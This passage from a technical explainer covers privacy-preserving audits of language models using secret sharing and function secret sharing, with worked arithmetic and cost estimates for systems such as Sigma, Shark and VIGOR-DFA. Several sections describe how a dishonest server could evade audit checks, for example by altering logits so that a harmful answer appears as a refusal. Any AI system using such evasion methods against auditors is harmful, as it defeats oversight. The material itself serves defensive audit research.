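The servers cannot multiply two values in memory, because inputs and memory values have different forms. Both servers receive each input x in encrypted form, along with encryptions of x times pieces of a secret key. A memory value y exists only as shares of y and of y times the key. Decrypting x with the key would give x, and decrypting it with y times the key gives xy. Each server has only shares of these numbers, so it gets a share of xy. The additional encryptions also give the servers shares of xy times the key, so xy can be a memory value in later steps. But nobody has an encryption of xy, so it can never be used as an input.

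These programs can still run a word filter in which both the rules and the prompt are secret. The filter reads the prompt one letter at a time and moves between states such as "nothing found" and "first three letters of a banned word found". The memory holds a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state. To update it, the program multiplies each memory value by an input that encodes the next letter and by an input that encodes the developer's rule for that state and letter, then adds up the results, so it never multiplies two memory values together. A computation that moves between states like this is called a branching program. Restricted-multiplication programs can also evaluate NC1, the class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows logarithmically with input length.

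The time and storage needed depend on the cryptographic assumption. The first scheme, from 2016, used the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that, in certain groups, someone who knows gᵃ and gᵇ cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. The scheme sometimes gives a wrong answer, and making errors rarer takes more time. For a program with a million steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the running time is about 10¹⁵ steps in the original version and 3 × 10¹⁰ in a later one, ignoring smaller factors. Schemes based on Paillier encryption, whose security is related to factoring large numbers, take time in proportion to the length of the program and have a negligible error rate on honestly chosen inputs. But they turn every input into nine ciphertexts, which together take up about 7 kilobytes at a common key size of 3,072 bits. A model with a billion weights would therefore occupy about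 7 terabytes on each server.

As described earlier, a dishonest developer could choose its inputs to cause errors. The fix by Capitão and colleagues makes the numbers in the computation longer as the number of inputs grows. By their formula for one lattice-based scheme, with 1,000 inputs of 16 bits each, every number would take up at least 36 kilobytes.

#### A network as a restricted program

The ban on multiplying two memory values together matters most for neural networks. In the first layer, a program can still square y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by rebuilding the second factor from the inputs. It multiplies y by w₁ and then x₁, separately multiplies y by w₂ and then x₂, and adds the results. In the second layer, rebuilding a factor means running the first layer again, separately for every number the program squares.

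Suppose each of twelve layers squares 100 numbers. The last layer then requires about 100 runs of the eleven layers below it, and each of those runs requires 100 runs of the ten layers below that. The first layer therefore runs about 100¹¹ = 10²² times.

The numbers also become too long. The Paillier scheme can handle values up to about a quarter as long as the key, or 768 bits in this example. An 8-bit number exceeds that limit after being squared seven times in a row. Rounding would keep the numbers short, but it depends on the digits of an intermediate result, and the program has only shares of the result as a whole. To round, it would have to compute every digit separately as a circuit.

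### What is possible in principle

None of this rules out evaluating a language model on two servers that never communicate. According to complexity theory, restricted-multiplication programs can even do part of the computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers, the kind of network behind almost all language models, can compute. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation for a single token is called a forward pass.

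If the number of layers is fixed and the precision grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, a forward pass belongs to the class TC0. Circuits in this class have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, they can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit of two-input gates can compute a majority with depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. TC0 therefore lies inside NC1, which homomorphic secret sharing covers.

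*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a version of this result and showed that a program with very little memory can write out the circuit. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than any practical model uses. The result depends on the model having a fixed depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that if a model repeats its layers more often for longer prompts, the upper bound rises with the number of repetitions.

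#### What the conversion would cost

In their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal use lookup tables. They treat all the numbers the model stores for one token as a single string of bits and build a circuit with a separate gate for each possible string. If the model stores 1,000 numbers of 16 bits per token, a table has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ entries. The proof requires only that the table grow polynomially with the length of the prompt, and they leave practical conversion to later work.

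Ordinary circuits for addition and multiplication would avoid the tables but not the repetition. In each attention layer, the result for one token can depend on every token before it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, two-input gates need at least ten levels to combine them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so twelve layers need at least 120 levels. The standard conversion to a restricted-multiplication program copies every intermediate result each time the circuit reuses it. This can double the program's size at every level, so 120 levels can require about 2¹²⁰, or 10³⁶, operations.

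This number is roughly 1,000¹². For a model with twelve layers, n¹² is a polynomial in the prompt length n, so the conversion counts as efficient in complexity theory. But a computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 40 billion years to finish it. Someone might find a better conversion, but the TC0 result doesn't provide one.

The result also covers only one token. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude models that read their own earlier output, as language models do when they write answers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of intermediate tokens it writes is proportional to the logarithm of the prompt length. If that number can grow as any polynomial in the prompt length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class that most researchers believe is much larger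 than NC1. An auditor could get around this by reconstructing each token, splitting it into new shares and sending these to the servers as part of the next input. A 500-token answer would then take 500 rounds with the auditor, though the servers would still not have to communicate with each other.

#### All circuits

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the restriction on multiplying intermediate results. It lets a server compute on encrypted data and use the encrypted result in further computation. In the multi-key version, the developer and the auditor can each encrypt under their own key. Two servers with pieces of the decryption keys can then turn the encrypted result into additive shares without exchanging messages. This works for every circuit, including a complete language model with ReLU, rounding and any number of layers. It relies on learning with errors, the assumption that linear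 equations are hard to solve when each one contains a small error. Shares that do not grow with the size of the circuit require a further assumption, that the encryption remains secure when it encrypts its own key.

Integrity checks also exist at this level. Capitão and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to build a version of the tag f(x) · sk that never fails for honest servers, though the servers must release longer, unrounded shares. Choudhuri and colleagues' proofs are no longer limited to computations with few steps.

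The remaining obstacle is the time each operation takes. A model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications per token. If each one took a millisecond on encrypted data, a single token would take more than 11 days on one processor. Homomorphic encryption also needs a slow step called bootstrapping, which removes the errors that build up in the encrypted numbers.

Homomorphic secret sharing that works directly on shares avoids bootstrapping and is getting faster. In *SIMD HSS and aHMAC from Interval Encoding*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) pack many numbers together so that one operation acts on all of them. From operation counts and small benchmarks, they estimate that this reduces the computation needed for multiplication by a factor of 6 to 10, and for multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers by a factor of up to 25 to 50. In the example above, a 50-fold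 reduction would cut the time per token from 11 days to about five and a half hours. An audit with 1,000 prompts and 500-token answers would still take more than 300 years on that processor.

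## How do systems run neural networks on secret shares anyway?

Working systems evaluate the network one layer at a time rather than as a single shared function, and the two servers exchange messages after nearly every step. The servers hold shares of the weights and of the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They use ordinary secret sharing for the matrix products and function secret sharing only for nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

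Exchanging messages lets the servers multiply two intermediate results, which restricted-multiplication programs cannot do. The servers can add a random number to any intermediate result, reveal the sum to each other and treat it as a new input. Running time then grows in proportion to the number of layers, so twelve layers take about twelve times as long as one.

### Multiplying two secrets

Donald Beaver published the standard method in 1991. Ahead of time, the dealer picks two random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and gives each server a share of each number. Cryptographers call the three numbers a Beaver triple.

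Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 3 and y = 4, and the triple is a = 5, b = 2 and c = 10. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x and its share of b from its share of y. The servers then reveal the results to each other and add them up:

d = x − a = 3 − 5 = −2

e = y − b = 4 − 2 = 2

These differences say nothing about the 3 and the 4, because neither server knows a or b. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

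xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de = 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12.

Both servers now know d and e, so each can compute its part of this sum alone. If numbers wrap around at 100, the shares might look like this:

| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 43 | 3 |
| y | 15 | 89 | 4 |
| a | 71 | 34 | 5 |
| b | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| c | 33 | 77 | 10 |
| d = x − a | 89 | 9 | 98, or −2 |
| e = y − b | 25 | 77 | 2 |
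| xy | 91 | 21 | 12 |

Server A, for instance, computes 33 − 2 × 90 + 2 × 71 − 4 = −9, which wraps around to 91. Only server A includes the de term, −4, because the sum would count it twice if both servers included it.

The same formula works for whole tables of numbers. If X holds the activations and W the weights, the dealer picks random tables A and B of the same sizes and shares them along with C = AB. The servers open D = X − A and E = W − B and compute shares of

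XW = C + DB + AE + DE.

This saves much communication. BERT-base, an older language model with 110 million weights, represents each token by 768 numbers. Multiplying a 128-token prompt by a 768 × 768 table of weights takes about 75 million multiplications. With a separate triple for each, the servers would open 151 million differences. With tables, they open one difference per entry, or about 688,000. The weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt, so the servers can open E once and keep it, as long as the dealer supplies a new A and a matching C each time. That leaves about 98,000 differences per prompt.

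### ReLU on a masked number

For the nonlinear steps, the servers use the masked inputs mentioned earlier. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai worked out the method in 2019:

1. The dealer picks a random mask r, gives each server a share of it, and splits the shifted function g(c − r) into two keys.
2. The servers add their shares of r to their shares of the activation x and open the masked input c = x + r.
3. Each server evaluates its key at c. Since c − r = x, the results are shares of g(x).

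For example, in ReLU on 4-bit signed numbers, the values 0 to 7 stand for themselves and 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. If the mask is 9 and x is 3, the servers see c = 12, and the keys give shares of ReLU(12 − 9) = 3. If x is −2 with the same mask, the servers see c = 7, and the keys give shares of ReLU(7 − 9) = 0. The masked input hides x for the same reason that a single share hides a secret.

The dealer can build these keys from the interval functions described earlier. The shifted ReLU equals c − 9 when c is 0 or from 9 to 15, and 0 when c is from 1 to 8. Both pieces are straight lines, so the keys only have to give the servers shares of the right slope and intercept. Each server multiplies its share of the slope by c and adds its share of the intercept.

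| | x = 3, c = 12 | x = −2, c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Server A's slope and intercept | 6 and 12 | 13 and 2 |
| Server B's slope and intercept | 11 and 11 | 3 and 14 |
| Sums, modulo 16 | 1 and 7 (or −9) | 0 and 0 |
| Server A's result | 6 × 12 + 12 = 84, or 4 | 13 × 7 + 2 = 93, or 13 |
| Server B's result | 11 × 12 + 11 = 143, or 15 | 3 × 7 + 14 = 35, or 3 |
| Sum of the results | 3 | 0 |

The servers don't learn which line applied, since they see only shares of the slope.

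The dealer can also build a second mask into the keys, so that evaluating them gives the servers shares of g(x) plus a new random number. The servers exchange these shares to get the masked input for the next step. Each nonlinear step then takes one exchange, in which each server sends a single number. The main older method, garbled circuits, encrypts a circuit gate by gate. According to Boyle and colleagues, it sends at least 64 times as much data while the computation runs and needs two exchanges instead of one.

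### Why a mask works only once

If two numbers have the same mask, the servers can compute their difference, as explained earlier. If every activation in a layer had the same mask, the servers would know the whole layer except for one unknown constant, and correctly guessing one activation would give them the rest. The dealer therefore makes a new mask and new keys for every activation in every layer, and does so again for every prompt. The weights can keep their masks across prompts, because masking an unchanged number again with the same mask gives the same result and reveals nothing new.

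A mask can also leak through the length of a key. In the ReLU example, a mask of 9 cuts the 16 possible inputs into three pieces: 0, 1 to 8, and 9 to 15. A mask of 0 or 8 gives only two pieces. If keys with two pieces were shorter, a server holding a short key could infer that the mask was 0 or 8. If it then received c = 12, it could work out that x was −4 or 4. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) guards against this by padding every key to the same shape. In a test on one nonlinear step of BERT-base, the padding increased the evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

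### Rounding after each multiplication

The servers also have to round, or the numbers would get longer in every layer. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) keeps 12 binary digits after the point, so each product has 24 and the servers have to drop 12 of them.

Some earlier systems let each server round its own share, even though the rounded shares may not add up to the rounded secret. Boyle and colleagues explain that if the numbers wrap around at a large enough value, the result is usually wrong only in its last digit but occasionally completely random. Gupta and colleagues report that later research found this shortcut insecure under the usual definition, so Sigma rounds exactly.

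Exact rounding also works on a masked number. Suppose the secret is 37, the mask is 85 and numbers wrap around at 100, so the servers see 22. Dropping the last digit of 37 should give 3. Dropping the last digits of 22 and 85 and subtracting gives 2 − 8 = −6, which needs two corrections:

- The masked number, 22, is smaller than the mask, 85, so the addition wrapped around. Adding 10 gives 4.
- The last digit of the masked number, 2, is smaller than the last digit of the mask, 5, so the addition carried a 1. Subtracting 1 gives 3.

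Each correction requires comparing a number the servers can see with one they cannot, and comparison keys let them do this. Sigma often avoids the wrap-around key when the secret is known to lie in the lower half of the range. In that case, the addition wrapped around exactly when the mask is in the upper half and the masked number is in the lower half. For 64-bit numbers, Gupta and colleagues' keys for this case are 17.5 times shorter than those of the 2021 design.

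Multiplying and then rounding takes two exchanges of messages. Boyle and colleagues showed that doing both in one exchange, with keys built only from a pseudorandom generator, would require solving a major open problem in function secret sharing.

### Curves and lookup tables

Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU. A common one is GELU, which looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off. ReLU turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0, while GELU turns them into about 0.841 and −0.159.

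A spline approximates such a curve with several pieces, each a straight line or a low-degree polynomial. The keys give the servers shares of the coefficients for the piece that contains the input, as they did for ReLU, which is a spline with two pieces. The 2019 design needed two comparison keys per piece. In 2021 Boyle and colleagues packed the coefficients of all the pieces into one comparison key. For 16-bit inputs and twelve straight pieces, this cut the total length of the two servers' keys from 427,008 bits to 19,040.

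Sigma computes GELU as ReLU minus a small correction. The correction is the same for x and −x (about 0.159 at both 1 and −1), and beyond 4 it is too small to represent with 12 binary digits after the point. A 256-entry table covering 0 to 4 in steps of 1/64 is therefore enough.

The servers have to read this table without learning which entry they are reading. *Pika* (Wagh, 2022) does this with distributed point functions. Suppose the table is (7, 5, 3, 2), with positions numbered from 0, and the servers need the entry at position 2. If the mask is 3 and positions wrap around at 4, the servers see 2 + 3 = 5, which wraps around to 1. The dealer has given them keys for the function that equals 1 at position 3, the mask, and 0 elsewhere. Each server rearranges the table so that position i holds the entry from position 1 − i, which gives (5, 7, 2, 3). The entry they need is now at position 3.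 Each server multiplies every entry by its share of the point function at that position and adds up the results. The two servers then hold shares of the entry, 3.

As in a private lookup, the servers have to process every table entry. Wagh puts the practical limit at inputs of about 20 to 25 bits, which means tables of up to about 33 million entries, while most secure systems use numbers of at least 32 bits. Most of the models Sigma was tested on need about 50 bits, and a full table for those would have about a million billion entries. Much of Sigma's design is therefore meant to shrink the input before the lookup.

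Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, shows how this works. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

1. The servers find the largest score and subtract it from all the others. For 128 scores this takes 127 comparisons in 14 exchanges of messages. Every score is now zero or negative.
2. They compute the exponentials. Anything below e⁻¹⁶ counts as zero, which leaves 65,536 possible inputs. Sigma splits each input into a multiple of 1/16 and a remainder, so that e^−2.53 becomes e^−2.5 × e^−0.03. Two tables of 256 entries and one multiplication then replace a table of 65,536, with about a hundredth of the computation.
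3. They look up one divided by the total. The largest score contributes e⁰ = 1, so the total lies between 1 and 128, and a table of 16,384 entries covers that range.

Normalisation, which keeps activations at a similar scale from layer to layer, divides by a square root. The number under the root can be very large or very small, so the servers convert it to a 13-bit form of scientific notation and then look it up in a table of 8,192 entries.

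These approximations hardly affect accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023, on predicting the next word of a passage. It was right 69.9% of the time on shares and 70.2% when run normally. But a small rounding difference can occasionally change a word, and everything after it may then differ, so an audited answer might not match the ordinary one word for word.

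### From ReLU to language models

The 2019 design needed few message exchanges but used long keys. The two keys for one ReLU on 16-bit numbers took 35,616 bits in total. The 2021 version cut this to 5,664 bits and added an efficient way to round exactly.

At about the same time, *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2022) applied masked inputs to complete image-recognition networks, up to the 18-layer ResNet18. The comparison in ReLU took one exchange of messages, whereas some earlier systems needed about ten for a ReLU. Computation had become a bigger bottleneck than communication. AriaNN ignores wrap-around when it compares a masked input with the mask, which gives a wrong answer less than once in a million comparisons.

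Orca, published in 2024, moved most of that computation to graphics processors. According to Gupta and colleagues, it classified an image with VGG16, a large network, in half a second, compared with 2.4 milliseconds without protection. But Orca's method for complicated functions required too much communication for language models. GELU and softmax alone would have required 1.1 terabytes of messages for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

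Sigma, by many of the same researchers, ran all of GPT-Neo with 4 gigabytes of messages. The times below are for one pass through the model with 128 tokens, using two machines with one graphics processor each, connected by a fast local network. They exclude the time to make and deliver the keys.

| Model | Weights | Time | Messages | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 1.7 seconds | 1 GB | 17 GB |
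| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 7.2 seconds | 4 GB | 76 GB |
| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 23 seconds | 12 GB | 255 GB |
| Llama2-13B | 13 billion | 38 seconds | 19 GB | 419 GB |

Gupta and colleagues report that Llama2-7B runs about 73 times slower this way than it does normally. A dealer with graphics processors can generate the keys in 20 seconds, but sending them takes 217 seconds, more than nine times as long as the computation that uses them. Xue and colleagues give nearly the same totals for one-time material, 17.1 gigabytes for BERT-base and 256 gigabytes for Llama2-7B, and attribute more than 90% of it to distributed point functions.

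All these figures assume semi-honest servers. Shark, a 2025 system from several of the researchers behind Sigma, adds protection against malicious ones. *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the dealer by letting the servers generate keys for point and comparison functions together.

FuseFSS (2026) replaces Sigma's separate designs for each nonlinear function with a single template. For each number, the servers evaluate one batch of comparisons, look up one set of coefficients, and then do a few ordinary multiplications. On the same hardware, Ma and colleagues reduced the time for BERT-base from 1.61 to 1.15 seconds and the keys from 18.1 to 13.7 gigabytes. The gain was smaller on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, where the time for 64 tokens fell from 10.9 to 8.9 seconds and the keys from 146 to 134 gigabytes.

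A hardware design from August 2026 goes further and sends almost no keys. A small protected circuit beside each server's graphics processor generates the keys and uses them immediately. Xue and colleagues report that this reduces the material delivered for BERT-base from 17.1 to 0.1 gigabytes, and the total time from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds. But the circuits replace the dealer, so secrecy depends on trusting the hardware.

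### What the compromise costs an audit

In plain function secret sharing, the servers never communicate with each other, and one pair of keys works for every input. Systems for neural networks lose both advantages.

The messages slow the computation most when the servers are far apart, as they may well be if separate organisations run them. Ma and colleagues' projections of FuseFSS's speed on slower networks imply about 1,100 exchanges for a single pass through BERT-base. When Gupta and colleagues ran Sigma over a connection with a 60-millisecond round trip and about a thirtieth of the bandwidth, BERT-base took 55 seconds instead of 1.7, and Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes instead of 23 seconds.

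A 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the model. If each pass took 23 seconds, one answer would take more than three hours, and 1,000 answers would take a pair of machines about 134 days. That is far less than the 300 years estimated earlier for encrypted computation with a smaller model, and the auditor could divide the prompts among many machines. The servers could also save time by keeping their shares of the work on earlier tokens. But every query uses up its keys, so they would still need new ones for each new token. In Ma and colleagues' measurements of the 7-billion-weight model, each additional token used about 1.4 gigabytes of keys. At that rate, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would use about 700 terabytes, and the leading models of 2026 are much larger.

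The servers can also see the architecture. Ma and colleagues assume by default that the weights are public too, though their method for nonlinear steps works equally well with secret-shared weights, which an audit would need. The amount of data the servers process reveals the length of each prompt. An auditor could hide this by padding all its prompts to the same length, but the servers would use up keys for the padding as well.

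## What does it cost to catch cheating servers on a language model?

Sigma and FuseFSS hide the weights and the prompts, but they rely on both servers following the protocol. A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. Suppose a model is about to begin a harmful answer with "Sure". Before the servers send the auditor their shares of the logits, a server friendly to the developer can add a large number to its share of the logit for "Sorry", so that the auditor sees a refusal.

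The dishonest server could also make a similar change in an earlier layer, and the honest server would carry the error forward. Systems that protect against malicious servers therefore tag every shared number, from the weights to the answer.

### Tags that the servers check themselves

For the tags described earlier, a client chose a secret multiplier and used it to check the result. In a neural network, the servers have to check the intermediate numbers themselves, but a server that knew the multiplier could forge tags. SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols, solves this by splitting the multiplier between the servers too.

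In the earlier example, arithmetic wraps around at 101, the value is 5, the multiplier is 17 and the tag is 85. Suppose server A's share of the multiplier is 60 and server B's is 58. To open the value, the servers reveal their shares of it, 40 and 66, which add up to 5. Each server then multiplies its share of the multiplier by 5 and subtracts the product from its share of the tag.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
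|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 60 | 58 | 17 |
| Value | 40 | 66 | 5 |
| Tag | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Tag − multiplier × 5 | 73 | 28 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 0, so the servers accept the 5. If server B had revealed 69 instead of 66, the opened value would be 8, and the last row would contain 95 and 56, which add up to 50. Server B could hide the change by reporting 6 instead of 56, but only if it already knew server A's 95. To prevent this, the servers commit to their numbers in the last row before revealing them.

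The developer's weights need tags too, though the developer must not learn the multiplier. For a weight of 37, the dealer gives the developer a random number, say 30, and gives the servers tagged shares of it. The developer announces the difference, 7. One server adds 7 to its share of 30, and each server adds 7 times its share of the multiplier to its share of the tag. The servers now hold tagged shares of 37.

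### Tags for products and gate keys

When the servers add tagged numbers or multiply them by public ones, they do the same arithmetic on the tags. To multiply two secrets, they use a Beaver triple whose three numbers are also tagged. After they open the differences d and e, the remaining steps are only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so the servers can compute the product's tag in the same way.

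ReLU and the other nonlinear steps need authenticated keys, which give each server a share of the result and a share of its tag, like the two-plane keys in VeriFSS. If a server evaluates its key at the wrong masked input or makes up an output, the value and the tag won't match, and a later check will almost certainly fail.

But a valid tag does not prove that the dealer supplied a correct triple because, as Xue and colleagues point out, tags authenticate individual numbers, not the relations between them. In the earlier multiplication of 3 by 4, the triple was 5, 2 and 10. If the dealer had supplied 11 instead of 10, with a valid tag, the servers would have computed 13 instead of 12 and every check would have passed. An audit with an outside dealer therefore depends on that dealer for correct answers as well as for secrecy.

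### One check for all the openings

For a single matrix product in BERT-base, the servers open about 98,000 numbers per prompt. Checking each one separately would add a lot of traffic, so the servers check them in batches. Each server computes the last row of the table above for every opened number, adds up the results, and reveals only the total.

A plain total would miss errors that cancel, such as server B adding 3 to one opened number and subtracting 3 from another. The servers therefore multiply each result by a random number before adding. They must choose these random numbers after opening the values, because otherwise server B could choose errors that still cancel. A wrong batch then passes with probability less than 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of possible values.

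The servers must run the check before they release the answer. Suppose server B adds 10 to an activation as the servers open it for a ReLU. If the activation was −50, ReLU returns 0 either way and the answer stays the same. If it was 5, ReLU returns 15 instead of 5 and the answer may change. Server B could then learn something about the activation from the answer. If the check runs first, the run fails in both cases.

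### Shark and LightShark

*Shark* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of protection to neural networks evaluated with function secret sharing. An outside dealer sends the two servers authenticated keys and tagged random numbers before the prompt arrives. A cheating server then can't get a wrong answer accepted, as long as the other server is honest.

Gupta and colleagues' published code generates keys as a separate step. In their instructions for testing a custom model, the user runs the key generator on both servers' machines. This is convenient for benchmarks, but in a real audit each server's operator could see both servers' keys and recover the secrets. An auditor would have to run the generator elsewhere and send each server only its own keys.

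*Grotto* (2023) halved the length of ordinary comparison keys, but *Shark* reported that nobody knew how to make Grotto's method work against malicious servers. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) solved this with authenticated comparison keys that keep Grotto's size advantage. In its experiments, LightShark ran 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than Shark and needed 66.7% less communication for BERT-base.

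### Three servers instead of a dealer

*Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, replaces the outside dealer with a third server. The three servers generate the keys among themselves, and the system tolerates cheating by any one of them. Shark also needs three organisations, counting the dealer, but a dishonest dealer can corrupt its results.

Mosformer uses the verifiable distributed point functions described earlier. These do not stop a server from evaluating a good key incorrectly, so Cheng and colleagues have the three servers perform the evaluations redundantly, which lets an honest server's work expose a wrong result.

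Each comparison of 32-bit numbers takes 18 rounds of messages and 760 bits of communication, and the number of rounds does not grow for longer numbers. A ReLU needs one round in a semi-honest system with a dealer, but Falcon, an earlier three-server system with malicious security, needs 1.6 times as many rounds as this system. Cheng and colleagues also use shorter numbers in the nonlinear steps, where the range of possible inputs is small. This cut running time by 30% and communication by 25%.

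In tests on a basic transformer, Mosformer was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than earlier three-server systems with the same protection. It lost at most 2% in accuracy and needed no retraining. On BERT and GPT-2, it was even faster than several semi-honest systems, though Cheng and colleagues did not name Sigma among them. That comparison counts only the time after the prompt arrives, so it leaves out key generation.

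### A dealer beside the graphics processor

The protected circuits in the previous section replace the dealer, but their design assumes that the rest of each server is honest. In October 2026, Xue and colleagues presented VIGOR-DFA, a successor that treats everything outside the circuit as a possible attacker, including the operating system and the graphics processor.

The circuit generates the keys, triples and tags, while the graphics processor does the large matrix products. The circuit accepts these results only after checking their tags. Xue and colleagues describe several ways in which a dishonest server could get around a careless version of this check:

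- It could submit correct numbers for checking and then swap them for others. The circuit therefore freezes a copy before it chooses the random numbers for the check, and afterwards uses only that copy.
- It could ask the circuit to tag a number of its own choosing. The circuit has no command for this.
- It could restart the circuit to make it reuse an old mask. The circuit records each use of its random material and makes new keys after a restart.

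Each number carries three independent tags. The chance that a wrong value passes is about 2⁻¹⁴⁸, even over four billion batches. The tags slow down the matrix products because the graphics processor has to process four numbers instead of one. Xue and colleagues estimate that BERT-base takes 3.83 seconds, 2.7 times as long as with the semi-honest hardware.

Each circuit holds the mask r and receives the masked input x + r, so it can compute x. Function secret sharing therefore adds no secrecy, and Xue and colleagues estimate that computing the nonlinear steps directly inside the circuit would be marginally faster, at 3.82 seconds. The hardware also doesn't stop a developer from supplying a different model, so preventing that still requires a commitment.

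### The bill for an audit

Xue and colleagues also estimated how much data and time a Shark-like system with an outside dealer would need. One BERT-base prompt would require 37.6 gigabytes of keys and other material, about 2.2 times as much as in a semi-honest system. The whole run would take 43.9 seconds, including 37.6 seconds to deliver the material. These numbers, like those for VIGOR-DFA, come from a performance model, whereas Ma and colleagues measured FuseFSS on real machines.

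| System | Catches a cheating server? | Basis | Material per prompt | Time per prompt | Material for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS | No | Measured | 13.7 GB | 1.15 seconds, plus delivery | 13.7 TB |
| Shark-like, with a dealer | Yes | Modelled | 37.6 GB | 43.9 seconds | 37.6 TB |
| VIGOR-DFA | Yes | Modelled | Under 1 MB | 3.83 seconds | Under 1 GB |

With a dealer, an audit of 1,000 prompts would take about 12 hours. Because the material does not depend on the prompts, the dealer can deliver it in advance, and the servers would then need less than two hours. Even if the tags added nothing to the size of the material, each prompt would take 22.4 seconds, mostly to deliver the material.

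This is practical for an audit of BERT-base, but that model does not write answers. A developer might use a model of this size as a filter that labels requests as safe or harmful, which takes one pass per request.

A 200-token answer from a model with 7 billion weights needs far more. The following estimate rests on four assumptions:

- The prompt has 128 tokens. In Xue and colleagues' model, one pass through Llama2-7B with an outside dealer then takes 563 gigabytes of material and 661 seconds.
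- The servers keep their shares of the work on earlier tokens, so that each new token requires only new work.
- Each new token needs 3.1 gigabytes. This is the 1.4 gigabytes derived from Ma and colleagues' semi-honest measurements, multiplied by 2.2 for malicious security.
- The network delivers one gigabyte per second, as it does in Xue and colleagues' model.

The first token then needs 563 gigabytes and the other 199 together need about 617 gigabytes, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes, which takes 20 minutes to deliver. For 1,000 answers, the dealer sends 1.2 petabytes, which takes about two weeks. If the servers had to repeat the whole pass for every token, the total would be about 113 petabytes and the audit would take more than four years on one pair of machines. An audit of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would need 563 terabytes and take about eight days.

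A model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards; Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that recent leading models often have hundreds of billions. The amount of key material grows more slowly than the number of weights, because only the nonlinear steps and roundings need keys. In Sigma's tests, a model with 13 billion weights needed 5.5 times as much key material as one with 1.3 billion. If that pattern continued, a model with 700 billion weights would need about 30 times as much as one with 7 billion, or roughly 36 terabytes per answer and 36 petabytes for the audit. Delivering the keys for the audit would take more than a year.

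The weights would also take up much more space. VIGOR-DFA stores 32 bytes per number on each server, including the tags, so 700 billion weights would occupy 22 terabytes on each. Some large models reduce computation by using only part of their weights for each token, but the choice of weights depends on the text, so skipping the others would reveal something about the prompt to the servers.

### Hidden tokens with known results

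Pal and colleagues propose a check with much less overhead. In their setting, a customer pays a company to run a particular model and worries that the company will use a cheaper one. The model's weights are public, and secret sharing or another method hides the customer's prompt. The customer already knows the correct logits for a few tokens, called sentinel tokens, and slips these into the prompt.

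1. A trusted party runs the real model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences at random and inserts its tokens at random positions in the prompt.
3. The customer also changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens influence each other. The sentinel tokens can influence only one another, so they do not affect the answer.
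4. The company runs the model on the hidden prompt and returns the logits for every position.
5. The customer compares the logits at the sentinel positions with the published ones.

The logits never match perfectly, because graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run. Pal and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of logits by adding up the absolute differences. They tested seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on 50,000 sequences each.

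| What changed | Smallest distance, Llama | Smallest distance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
| A slight simplification of the weight tables | 833 | 7,223 |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

When only rounding changed, the distance was at most 10.91. Pal and colleagues recommend rejecting any distance above a threshold between 15 and 20, which would catch even a model that had trained for one step on a single extra text.

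#### How a server can still cheat

A server that knew the sentinel positions could run the real model there and return arbitrary results elsewhere. With a 100-token prompt and three sentinels, there are 176,851 possible sets of positions, so the server is very unlikely to guess all three. But it can tamper with a single position, which will not be a sentinel 100 times out of 103.

This hardly matters to Pal and colleagues' customer, because a company that skips one position saves almost no computing. It matters a great deal in an audit, because the model's next word depends on the logits at the last position. The server could turn "Sure" into "Sorry" by changing only those logits, and it would escape detection about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues advise against using this version alone with secret sharing.

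The second version also protects the ordinary tokens. The customer picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the numbers that represent each token. A small trained program then tries to recognise the pattern at every position from the model's final activations. If the server replaces the activations at one position, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of matching the hidden pattern there.

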